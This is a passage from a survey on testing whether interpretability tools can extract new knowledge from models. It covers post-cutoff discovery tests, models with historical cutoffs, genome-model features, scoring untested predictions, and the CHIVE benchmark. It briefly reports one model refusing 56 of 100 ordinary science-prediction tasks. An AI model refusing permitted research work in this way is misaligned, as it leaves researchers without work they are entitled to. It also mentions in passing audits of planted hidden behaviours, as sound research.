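Investigators can also use discoveries made after a model's training cutoff, the date its training data end. They can take a question that was open at the cutoff, work out what the model implies about it, and compare this with what scientists established later. Unlike in simulated physics, where investigators write the law themselves, the answer comes from nature and is hidden from the model only because it was established after the cutoff.

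Tests that use discoveries made after a model's training cutoff come closer than planted tests to the purpose of microscope AI, which is to learn from a model something that nobody knows yet. But unlike with planted tests, investigators can't be sure that the answer was absent from the training data, and many predictions have no known answer because nobody has tested them.

Most researchers train a model on old text and test it on discoveries made after that text was written. This saves years of waiting for new discoveries, but the analyst already knows the answers and may choose the questions and settings that happen to work.

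### Materials science up to a chosen year

Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019), in *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, trained Word2vec on 3.3 million scientific abstracts to look for new thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity. Word2vec is a small network that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. Chemical formulas count as words, so materials that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors. The researchers ranked materials by the cosine similarity of their vectors to the vector for "thermoelectric".

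A material can score highly without appearing in an abstract with the word "thermoelectric". For example, CsAgGa₂Se₄ is strongly linked to "chalcogenide", "band gap" and "optoelectronic", as are many known thermoelectrics. Tshitoyan and colleagues treated such materials as predictions.

"Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature" (2019) trained separate word vectors on 18 sets of abstracts with cutoffs from 2001 to 2018, then took the 50 highest-ranked materials from each that had not yet been studied as thermoelectrics. On average, these were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in thermoelectric research within five years, but only three times as likely as a random unstudied material with a band gap, which most thermoelectrics need. Someone who knew only to choose materials with a band gap could have achieved much of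 the eightfold gain without the vectors.

The researchers computed these predictions from the network's weights, without querying it. In a network this simple, the two methods differ little because, apart from the lengths of the vectors, the similarity is the same number that the network uses to predict whether the material will appear near "thermoelectric".

A material counts as a success in this test if researchers went on to study it, whether or not it worked well, so a network that had learned only which families of materials were fashionable could also have scored well. Physics-based calculations make this explanation less likely. Among 7,663 materials that no abstract had linked to thermoelectrics, the ten highest-ranked had an average calculated power factor (one component of thermoelectric performance) of 40.8, compared with 11.5 for all the candidates and 17.0 for known thermoelectrics.

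### Language models that stop in the past

Other groups now train language models with fixed cutoffs. *SciTBERT* (2026) is a family of 13 models, one for each year from 2013 to 2025, trained on papers, patents and web text. Each has its own tokenizer, because a vocabulary built from later papers could reveal later terms. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trains models on Polish text from before 1918, lists several similar families built so that knowledge of later events would not inflate scores on forecasting tests.

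A model with an earlier cutoff can be tested on larger discoveries. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a model with 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They propose testing whether such models can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter that Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Turing's 1936 paper, but they report no result for this test yet. The model's surprisal was higher for descriptions of events after its cutoff, especially events of the 1950s and 1960s. After seeing examples, it also wrote a few correct Python programs, all of which were a single line long or made small changes to an example.

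Levine and colleagues call such models "contamination-free by construction", but theirs contains information about the United Nations and the division of Germany. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, measured this kind of leak. They asked several historical models, including their own TypewriterLM, about 1,744 events. The table shows the share of events for which each model gave correct information that wasn't in the question.

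| Model | Cutoff | Events before the cutoff | Events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, larger instruction set | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 1.2% | 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

When Luo and colleagues also required the correct year, no model recalled more than 0.1% of later events. The last two rows are weak evidence of a clean cutoff, because those models recalled almost nothing from before it either.

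Luo and colleagues traced two leaked answers, about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to library records that gave the year a series began. A 1960s volume of a journal founded in 1890 could therefore pass a filter for text from before 1913. Modern introductions and footnotes in old books also add later text. Levine and colleagues found that newer software for transcribing scanned pages can insert modern facts by mistake.

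Post-training, which turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions, can also introduce knowledge from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues used one modern Claude model to grade talkie's answers and another to hold conversations with it. An earlier version of talkie wrote in listicles after this process. Luo and colleagues were stricter, allowing the answers in their training set to contain only basic grammatical words and words from a passage written before 1913.

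A model may also have seen data from after the date in its name. The model card *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)* says the standard GPT-1900 was trained on some later data. According to *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, another version was trained further on physics texts from before 1905, which could include Planck's quantum hypothesis of 1900.

Researchers can test a model's cutoff from its behavior, but not precisely. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) measured a Chinese model's surprise at histories that scholars compiled after its 1840 cutoff. Surprise rose for events after 1840, but it also rose in models of older text that had different cutoffs. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) used the verb tenses with which models continue phrases such as "In 2021 there" to estimate the cutoffs of 13 models. The average error was 0.85 years, compared with 2.71 years for a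 method based on surprise. An error of ten months could invalidate a test that uses papers published six months after the cutoff, though it hardly matters for a model with a 1913 cutoff.

### Predicting the results of new experiments

Testing an existing model on results published after its cutoff avoids having to train a new one. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) wrote 405 questions about physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after 31 March 2025. They described each experiment and asked 15 models to predict the outcome. The models were right 14% to 26% of the time, and human experts about 20%.

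The experts were much better than the models at recognising which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the experiments they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however confident they were. A model's correct predictions are of little use to someone who wants to learn from it if nothing distinguishes them from the wrong ones.

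The date limit used by Sehwag and colleagues may not rule out leaks from training data, as they say it does, because some of the models they tested came out in late 2025 and could have been trained on studies from the spring. Publication dates are also an imperfect guide, because many papers circulate as preprints first. *InquiTree* (2026), which found that agents did worse on papers published after their training cutoffs, describes the date as only an approximate test of what a model has seen, and some of the cutoffs it uses are estimates.

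Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dealt with this problem in *Science Prediction Universe* by using unpublished experiments. Agents had up to eight hours, web search and a GPU to rank a set of candidates, such as chemical reactions with different additives, by their measured outcome. Their score is the rank correlation with the measurements, where 1 is perfect and random rankings average 0.

On 100 public tasks based on recent papers, the thirteen combinations of model and settings had average scores from 0.227 to 0.478, after adjusting for differences in which tasks they completed. On 34% to 52% of tasks, they beat a threshold that random rankings exceed 5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average but refused 56 of the tasks, mostly in chemistry, biology and medicine. GPT-6 Astra completed all 100 and scored 0.431 at medium effort. Maximum effort took nearly five times as long and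 did not improve its score.

Because the agents could search the web, Tu and colleagues removed identifying details from the tasks, logged all searches, and told agents to stop if they found the original study. The 16 private tasks used results the laboratories had never released. Twelve of the thirteen combinations still ranked these experiments better than chance. The exception, Claude Fable 5.1, had scores on only two tasks.

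The scores depended heavily on what the agents had to predict. The agents ranked one set of battery electrolytes almost perfectly by electrical conductivity (0.89 to 0.95), but scored between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking the same liquids by the voltage range they could withstand. On the public tasks, the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33), so agreement among models is weak evidence that a prediction is correct.

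Both studies only prompted the models, so their results provide a black-box baseline that a tool for reading activations would have to beat on the same experiments.

### Features in genome and protein models

Models trained on DNA or protein sequences are a natural place to look for knowledge that isn't in any paper. They aren't trained on scientific text, so they can't repeat a published description of a gene, and analysts have to extract the knowledge from the models' internals.

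The *LAMBDA* benchmark tested a feature that a sparse autoencoder had found in the genome model Evo 2. The feature responds to prophages, stretches of viral DNA that have become part of a bacterium's genome. It had an average Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a classifier using the same model. A coefficient of 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The feature picked out prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy signals in others.

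This test measures how well a feature generalizes to other genomes, but it doesn't show a discovery, because researchers had already named the feature using known prophages. To test for discovery, an analyst would have to freeze the annotation database at a certain date, list the unlabelled sequences that activate the feature, and wait for experiments on them.

The databases are also incomplete. *Decoding functional proteome information in model organisms using protein language models* reports that 1,012 yeast proteins and 9,158 proteins of the roundworm *C. elegans* lacked at least one of three kinds of annotation. *Graph2GO* reports that experiments have covered proteins unevenly, and 5,716 of the 15,133 human proteins in its data had no domain annotation (domains are the structural units of a protein). If a feature responds to a protein without the expected label, the feature may be wrong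 or the label may be missing.

A label added after the cutoff isn't always independent confirmation, because programs assign some database annotations automatically. Agreement between a feature and such an annotation may only show that the model and the annotation program detect similar patterns. Features can also reflect labels used in fine-tuning. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* warns that its autoencoder's features are not independent of the heat-stability labels, because the team had already trained the underlying model on them.

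### When users may have supplied the answer

In September 2026, a dispute drew attention to a leak that is harder to check. Anthropic announced that Claude had identified an unusual enzyme system, whose function is still unknown, in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 agents searched DNA data for 21 hours and chose 20 genes for closer study. An agent noticed that one of these genes was next to short repeated sequences resembling those of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

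Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They had not published their findings, but had shared key ones with Claude while regularly using it to write code and draft manuscripts. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his concern that Anthropic had used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biology team had no access to them. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work.

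Mestre told CNN that the two results are "essentially the same finding", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. If Claude had no access to the Copenhagen work, the match is the kind a time-based test looks for, because an independent team had reached the same result. If Claude learned of the work in training, the match is not evidence that it can make discoveries. Outsiders can't tell which is true without Anthropic's records.

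One check would be to repeat the search with a version of Claude whose training ended before the Copenhagen group made its discovery, which Mestre dates to more than a year ago. If the older model also found the repeats, a leak through training could not explain its success. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the older model might just be weaker. Either way, the agents found the repeats by searching a database, so the result is weak evidence of what biological knowledge the model itself contains.

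Tu and colleagues' private tasks could have the same weakness. A model can't find unpublished results online, but it could still learn them if someone in the laboratory pastes them into a chat that a developer later uses for training.

### Scoring predictions that nobody has tested

Suppose an analyst examines a model and flags 100 genes that may help repair DNA. Over the next six years, experiments confirm 12 of them, compared with 3% of all the genes the analyst could have flagged.

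A random selection of 100 genes would contain 3 confirmed ones on average, and 12 or more only about once in 20,000 tries. Luck is therefore very unlikely to explain the analyst's list, unless the confirmed genes are closely related and experimenters confirmed them together. Flagged genes were four times as likely as the average gene to be confirmed.

Some of the other 88 predictions may have failed a test, but many may never have been tested. The share of correct predictions could therefore be anywhere from 12% to nearly 100%.

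It would also be premature to conclude that the model knows which genes repair DNA. A gene counts as confirmed only if someone tests it and the test succeeds, so

share confirmed = share tested × share of tests that succeed.

Two very different models could produce the same 12 confirmations.

| Genes | Tested | Tests that succeed | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All genes | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| Flagged by model A | 40% | 30% | 12% |
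| Flagged by model B | 15% | 80% | 12% |

Model A has learned which genes biologists find interesting, but the genes it flags are no more likely than others to pass a test. Model B has learned something about DNA repair. Counting failed tests would distinguish the two models, but researchers often don't publish failures. A laboratory could instead test 20 randomly chosen genes that a model flagged and 20 random others, without knowing which is which. If the earlier tests were typical, about 6 genes in each group would pass for model A, while about 16 of the flagged genes and 6 of the others would pass for model B.

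The base rate also depends on the comparison group. If the model flagged only genes from families already known to repair DNA, and experiments confirmed 8% of all genes in those families, a random selection from them would equal or exceed the analyst's 12 about one time in ten. Tshitoyan and colleagues' gain fell from eightfold to threefold when they compared their predictions with materials that have a band gap.

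The measured success rate also depends on how long after the cutoff the predictions are checked. Of the top five materials that Tshitoyan and colleagues' network would have predicted in 2009, researchers reported one as a thermoelectric in 2012 and two more after eight or nine years. Nobody had studied the other two. If unstudied materials counted as failures, the network's success rate would be 20% after five years and 60% after nine.

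Tu and colleagues' benchmark doesn't have this problem, because the laboratories had measured every candidate the agents ranked. But it can only test predictions about experiments that somebody already thought worth doing.

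## Confirming expected structure and finding unexpected structure

An analyst who asks a genome model which genes repair DNA has already chosen what to look for, so the question will not uncover a process that the model has learned about but biologists have never named. Confirming a structure means checking that a model contains something the analyst can already describe, whereas discovering one requires the analyst to come up with the description. Microscope AI needs discovery, but many of the clearest results from planted testbeds are confirmations.

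A linear probe can only confirm structure the analyst already expects, because training it requires labels and choosing the labels requires a hypothesis. Probes in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* recovered many human chess concepts from the program's activations, although AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without human games. But those probes could not have found a concept that no human had named.

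A failed probe is also hard to interpret. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a 270-million-parameter chess transformer. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in its deeper ones. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". The deeper layers may have dropped the human concepts, or they may store them in a form that the probe cannot read, as Othello-GPT did with the colours of the discs.

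### How much the analyst already knows

Most studies fall between pure confirmation and pure discovery, depending on what the analyst knew at the start.

| The analyst knows | Example | What remained to be found |
|---|---|---|
| The exact answer | Belief states in small transformers | Whether the activations match a calculated shape |
| Its general form | Pando's hidden rules | Which of ten named fields the rule uses, and how |
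| Only the subject | The mechanism of modular addition | How the network adds |
| Nothing | Altered physics without a hint | That there is something to find |

The work on belief-state geometry confirmed an expected structure, because Shai and colleagues could calculate the fractal before they trained a network. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues tell the analyst the field names but not the rule. Nanda and colleagues knew that their network added numbers, but they did not expect a particular algorithm and found the circles by inspecting the trained network. Auditors in AuditBench also have no particular answer to look for, since the hidden behaviour could be almost anything. The agents that explored simulated rooms had the least information, because nobody had told them that a law might be different.

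Othello-GPT's relative board representation belongs in the second row. Researchers already knew that the network represented the board but not how, and they thought of labeling squares "mine" and "yours" only after linear probes for black and white had failed.

The number of questions an analyst needs depends heavily on what they already know about the model. Suppose a model answers yes or no based on ten on/off fields. If the analyst knows that the rule uses at most three of them, 26,632 rules are possible, and guaranteeing the right one takes at least 15 yes/no answers. If the analyst knows only that some rule exists, 2¹⁰²⁴ are possible, and identifying the right one takes all 1,024 answers. An analyst who doesn't know which inputs could matter cannot count the possible rules.

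Unexpected structure also becomes expected once someone publishes it. The circular method for modular addition was a discovery in 2023, but anyone who has read about it can now fit the formula to a new network. They might then mistake a network that uses the "pizza" algorithm for one that uses the circular, or "clock", algorithm.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a similar distinction to explain the mixed record of sparse autoencoders. In the tasks where these tools do badly, someone names a concept and the tool has to detect it in a text or make a model express it. In one evaluation with 113 yes/no questions, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player, classifiers trained on an autoencoder's features did no better than classifiers trained directly on the model's activations. In another evaluation with 500 concepts,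 prompting a language model beat the autoencoder at both detection and steering.

Peng and colleagues attribute the poor detection results to the autoencoder's features only approximately rebuilding the activations, so that they contain less information about any concept the analyst could name. This loss doesn't matter much when the goal is to discover concepts, such as those that predict clicks on news headlines, because an autoencoder produces a list to choose from, while a classifier must be given the concept.

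Peng and colleagues call a concept unknown if the researcher could not have named it in advance as the answer. The concept itself may be familiar: "surprise" would count if nobody knew beforehand that it predicted clicks. This standard is lower than finding knowledge that no human has, and it corresponds to knowing only the subject.

Planted testbeds support the argument only in part. The best autoencoders recovered most of the Othello board without labels. But autoencoders did not help Pando's analysts, who didn't know the rule, and in AuditBench they revealed a few behaviours but added little on average. The headline study and similar successes also have no answer list. Researchers can check whether a concept predicts clicks on new headlines, but not how many useful concepts the autoencoder missed.

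### When the analyst has already read the answer

AI agents can now carry out much of an interpretability study, and researchers often test them by checking whether they reproduce a published analysis. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) built such an agent and investigated what its good scores meant.

The evaluation used six published circuits, including the one for indirect object identification. The agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, received the list of components in a circuit and had to explain what each one does. It could read attention patterns, apply the logit lens and swap activations between inputs. In each round it wrote three to five hypotheses and designed experiments to test them, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. Claude then grouped components with similar roles. A judge, GPT-5, matched each explanation to one of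 the descriptions in the original paper.

The agent's results were close to the published analyses, though rarely identical. But a one-shot baseline, which wrote its explanation from a fixed set of experimental results, did about as well. This comparison covered only the final explanations, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas on new kinds of sentences, which the baseline could not do. Barez and colleagues similarly report that activation oracles have brought interpretability agents no clear gains.

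The matching procedure also makes a good score easier to get. Published analyses sort the components into two to seven groups. A judge who picked descriptions at random would be right half the time with two groups and 14% of the time with seven.

A more serious problem is that models may remember the published circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental results, it named the components and their roles. The answer they print puts 16 of the 18 attention heads in their published groups and has two wrong entries. The judge also remembered parts of the circuit. During the study, Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the paper's terms, so a reader of the transcripts could easily have missed the problem.

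Claude said it did not know the published analysis of a different circuit, one that tracks which box holds each object, but it still guessed an algorithm much like the published one. Only a few kinds of role appear in this literature, such as copying a name or attending to the previous word, so an informed guess is often right.

To find out whether the agent used its evidence, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments on the indirect-object circuit. They replaced each result with

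(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled,

and increased α from 0 to 1. The scores of both systems fell substantially only when α exceeded 0.7. The agent was therefore not just reciting the paper. At lower noise levels, it may have relied on memory or recognised the pattern through the noise, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. A run in which the agent explains each component without any experiments, graded by the same judge, would measure directly how much memory and guessing contribute.

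The published answers were not always reliable either. One head in Pythia-160M had the label "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support this. Haklay and colleagues checked 150 examples of general text and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them, though the label might still be right for the sentences in the original task. They also ran three tests on 500 examples for the box-tracking circuit and found that several heads in the largest group did not behave as described. A grader who relied on the published description would mark an agent wrong for reporting this.

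Their proposed remedy needs no published answer. An attention head has one set of weights that determines where it looks and another that determines what it copies. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. The distance between two heads is

dist(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ ( √JSD(look) + √JSD(copy) ),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the probabilities for the next token change after each swap. A good grouping puts each head close to its own group and far from the others. For a head whose average distance is *a* to its own group and *b* to the nearest other group, the silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*). It approaches 1 for a tight group and is negative when the head fits better elsewhere.

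| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent's groups | One-shot groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The published groups score well above random ones, which suggests that the measure detects real structure. In four of the five circuits, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree better with the published one. However, the measure doesn't evaluate the explanations, so an analyst who groups the heads correctly but describes every group wrongly would get a perfect score. Swapping two heads in different layers could also make them look unrelated when they do the same job on differently encoded inputs. Haklay and colleagues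 call the measure a proof of concept.

Randomly drawn rules, as in Pando, avoid the memory problem altogether.

### Hidden lists, decoys and empty models

One way to test discovery is to run an unsupervised method on a model with many planted structures and compare the method's output with a hidden list of them. The board-game scores for autoencoders come close to this, but the graders used the list to pick the best feature for each property. A high score therefore shows that a good feature exists among thousands, but not that an analyst without the list would have noticed it. A stricter test would require the analyst to submit, say, twenty features with descriptions before anyone opens the list.

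Decoys measure how often a method selects something worthless. In Pando, the fields that a rule ignores serve as decoys, and an analyst who names one has made a countable mistake. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) applies a statistical version called knockoffs to features from sparse autoencoders. Suppose an analyst wants to know which features are related to an outcome, such as whether a film review is positive. For each feature, the analyst generates a fake one that is correlated with the other features in the same way but carries no extra information about the outcome. The analyst then fits a model to real and fake features together and computes

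*W*ⱼ = importance of feature *j* − importance of its fake.

A useless feature is as likely to lose to its fake as to beat it, so the number of large wins by fakes estimates the number of large wins by useless features. The analyst keeps the features with *W*ⱼ ≥ τ, where τ is the smallest *t* that satisfies

(1 + number of *W*ⱼ ≤ −*t*) / (number of *W*ⱼ ≥ *t*) ≤ *q*.

If 60 features beat their fakes by at least *t* and 5 fakes beat their originals by as much, the ratio is (5 + 1)/60, or 10%. The expected share of false discoveries is then at most *q*, provided the fakes are good copies. Good copies of autoencoder features are difficult to make, because a common recipe assumes that values follow a bell curve, and most of these features are zero most of the time. The analyst must also choose the outcome, so the method tests discovery within a known subject.

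An analyst can also study a model that contains nothing to find. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of tests. Without that correction, an analyst who checks 200 parts of a model with nothing to find at the usual 5% level should expect about ten false findings.

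*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. Many of the model's activation patterns correlated with whether the review was positive. A standard correction would remove these correlations, but a simple probe predicted the sentiment better than chance. As in Abdullah X's untrained transformers, the activations of a model with random weights still carry information about the input.

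The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with empty versions of itself as well as with chance. An empty version might have entirely random weights, a few reset layers or a randomly rotated representation, or be a checkpoint from partway through training. Random weights show what the architecture and the input provide without learning, while an early checkpoint shows whether a structure appeared late in training.

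Random weights are a poor control for a blind audit because auditors can easily recognise a network that produces gibberish. A better control is a copy of the same model fine-tuned in the same way on harmless data, such as documents that give the correct temperature for baking cakes. If an auditor finds a hidden belief in this copy, that is a false positive. Sheshadri and colleagues included no such controls.

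Testing for structure that the builders did not foresee is harder, because they cannot list it in advance. Such structure has turned up by accident, as when Alex found a bug in Jane Street's hand-written network, and when Wang and colleagues found that half of the two-field trees they checked in Pando depended on only one field. Builders can make such surprises more likely by drawing structures at random and not examining the results until analysts have submitted their findings. They can then work out the consequences by brute force if the structures are small enough, as Wang and colleagues' trees were.

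### True findings that are missing from the list

An analyst who reported that one of those two-field trees depends only on price would be right about the model, but a grader comparing the answer with the fields in the planted tree would mark it incomplete.

Suppose investigators plant ten structures, and an analyst submits twenty claims, eight of which match planted structures. The score depends on how the grader treats the other twelve.

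| Treatment of the twelve unlisted claims | Score |
|---|---|
| Ignore them | 8 of 10 planted structures found (80%) |
| Count them as false | 8 of 20 claims correct (40%) |
| Test them, and six hold up | 14 of 20 claims correct (70%) |

Testing unlisted claims takes more work but is the only fair way to score them, because ignoring them rewards analysts for submitting long lists of guesses, and counting them as false punishes analysts for finding something new. Haklay and colleagues' judge had to assign every explanation to a published description, so it could not ignore unlisted explanations, count them as false or test them, and it would have matched a new and correct explanation to the closest wrong description.

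To test an unlisted claim, the grader can turn it into a prediction about the model before collecting evidence. If an analyst claims that a model recommends bottled water too often, the grader can write a hundred new requests for travel advice and compare the fine-tuned model's answers with the original model's. Someone who knows the claim should predict the answers better than someone who doesn't. If the original model has the same habit, the claim is true but doesn't describe an effect of the planted training. A safety auditor would still want to know about such habits, so the grader should report them separately.

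A claim that passes this test may not be the only correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives two reasons why incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Several explanations may predict the same observations, and analysts can reduce this problem by allowing only simple explanations. A network may also have several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, and separating them takes more targeted interventions. If two pathways each produce the right answer, disabling either one alone doesn't change the answer. If the answer list names only one of them, an analyst who found the other would be marked wrong.

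Two analysts working separately can estimate what share of the unforeseen structure each has found, though nobody can calculate it exactly. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many they catch again. If one analyst makes 14 confirmed claims, the other makes 12, and 8 appear in both sets, the estimated total is 14 × 12 / 8 = 21. Together they have found 18, so about three remain. Analysts who use the same tools will tend to find the same things, which makes the estimate too low.

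Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, had no list of known concepts to check against, so they tested whether people could learn from the concepts they found. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with worse lines it had considered, and searched for a sparse direction *v* in its activations with *v*·*z*(chosen) ≥ *v*·*z*(worse) at each step. This required no human labels. They kept only directions that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games and whose example positions could teach an earlier version of AlphaZero to choose the same moves. They then gave puzzles to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles for the same concepts. The grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move on 13 of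 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 51 after it. All four improved, and scores rose on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. They controlled for general learning in the earlier version of AlphaZero by also training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they had no similar control for the grandmasters. The improvement is therefore good evidence that AlphaZero's solutions are instructive, but weaker evidence that each direction corresponds to a concept the players learned.

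## Whether success on planted models carries over to natural behaviour and frontier models

Most of the behaviour that people want explained in working models was not planted, and neither were the chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero. Scores on planted models are therefore useful mainly if they predict how well a tool will do on natural behaviour. Researchers can test this by checking whether the tools that rank highest on planted models also rank highest on natural behaviour, or whether a tool that improves an analyst's results on planted models also improves them on natural behaviour.

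Comparing rankings needs many tools, because two random rankings of three tools have a one in six chance of matching exactly, but testing uplift needs only one. Both tests need a correct answer about behaviour whose cause nobody recorded in advance. One way to get that answer is to change the model's input and observe how its behaviour changes.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues presented a method of this kind called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). They sampled 30 responses from a model to each of 4,714 prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots. An investigator model, Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flagged unexpected behaviour that appeared in at least 30% of them. It then edited the prompt in 10 to 15 ways, collected 30 new responses for each edit, and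 measured how often the behaviour occurred. A judge scored how well these experiments supported the investigator's explanation of the behaviour.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by max, rounds down and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the parameters a and b, it made the mistake in 1 of 30. It made the mistake in about 93% of responses when the function appeared without the rest of the script, and in about 57% when the parameters were named upper and lower. The names seem to lead Gemma to expect a range, even though it traces the arithmetic correctly.

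Karvonen and colleagues base the correct answers only on the measured effects of the edits, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item is a claim that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out the edits in between. The false claims are plausible, since the investigator had thought each of them worth testing.

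They also removed claims with a vague mechanism, edits whose effect did not recur when an agent repeated them, and edits that changed several things at once. For Gemma, this left 1,294 of 4,433 claims.

### No uplift from three tools

A second model, the predictor, read the original conversation and one claim, then gave the probability that the claim was true. The baseline predictor had no other information. Each of the others could also make up to five calls to one tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tools were activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a natural-language autoencoder, which is a model trained to describe an activation in ordinary prose. The table gives the AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5.

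| The predictor had | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of them made Gemini much worse. The result was the same on a second model, Qwen3-8B, and on the full set of 4,433 claims. Changing the number of tool calls or the amount of text per call never moved Opus's score by more than 0.012. Karvonen and colleagues also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve each tool's prompts and settings, without success.

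The tools did influence the predictor. With the natural-language autoencoder, Opus changed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually towards "this edit will have no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, an overall loss of about two points.

Some of the tool's readings were useful, but at least one misled Opus. In the useful case, Gemma wrongly explained a piece of decompiled code as a trick to prevent compiler optimisation. The tool's descriptions at that point were all about optimisation and didn't mention decompilers, and Opus correctly inferred that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it without the surrounding code. In the misleading case, a user asked what goals streamers set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default value elsewhere in the prompt.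 The tool's descriptions were about famous streamers, so Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. Without the tool, Opus had given the right answer.

### Why implanted habits may be easier to notice

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that planted habits can be detected through content that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, an analyst can find the hidden word in a Taboo model by looking at which concepts are active just before the model answers and picking one that appears nowhere in the text. This fits the earlier finding that narrow fine-tuning leaves a readable trace of its topic even when the model processes unrelated web pages.

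The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. For example, the names max and min are visible, but it is hard to tell whether they affect the behaviour. A judge searched the natural-language autoencoder's output for explicit statements that the edited feature causes the behaviour, and found them for only 3 of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims, but also for 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the baseline's prediction raised its AUROC by 0.001.

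The failure resembles the one in Pando, where sparse autoencoders showed which field the model was reading but not whether its rule used that field. Pando's result was therefore a better guide to how sparse autoencoders would perform than AuditBench's, where they helped with a few behaviours. Activation oracles were among the best white-box tools on some of AuditBench's models, but that success did not carry over to CHIVE, where they gave no uplift.

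The CHIVE comparison did not include relevance patching, Pando's most successful tool. Relevance patching traces an answer back to the parts of the input that influenced it, a relationship missing from the three tools' output. Karvonen and colleagues mention that activations alone may be unable to support causal claims and that analysts may need access to the weights or circuits.

### What CHIVE cannot show

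Karvonen and colleagues let the predictors read activations but not change them or the prompt, because changing either would amount to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. This rule excludes steering and activation patching, so CHIVE provides no evidence about those methods. It is unclear whether the rule would allow gradient methods, which estimate the effect of an intervention.

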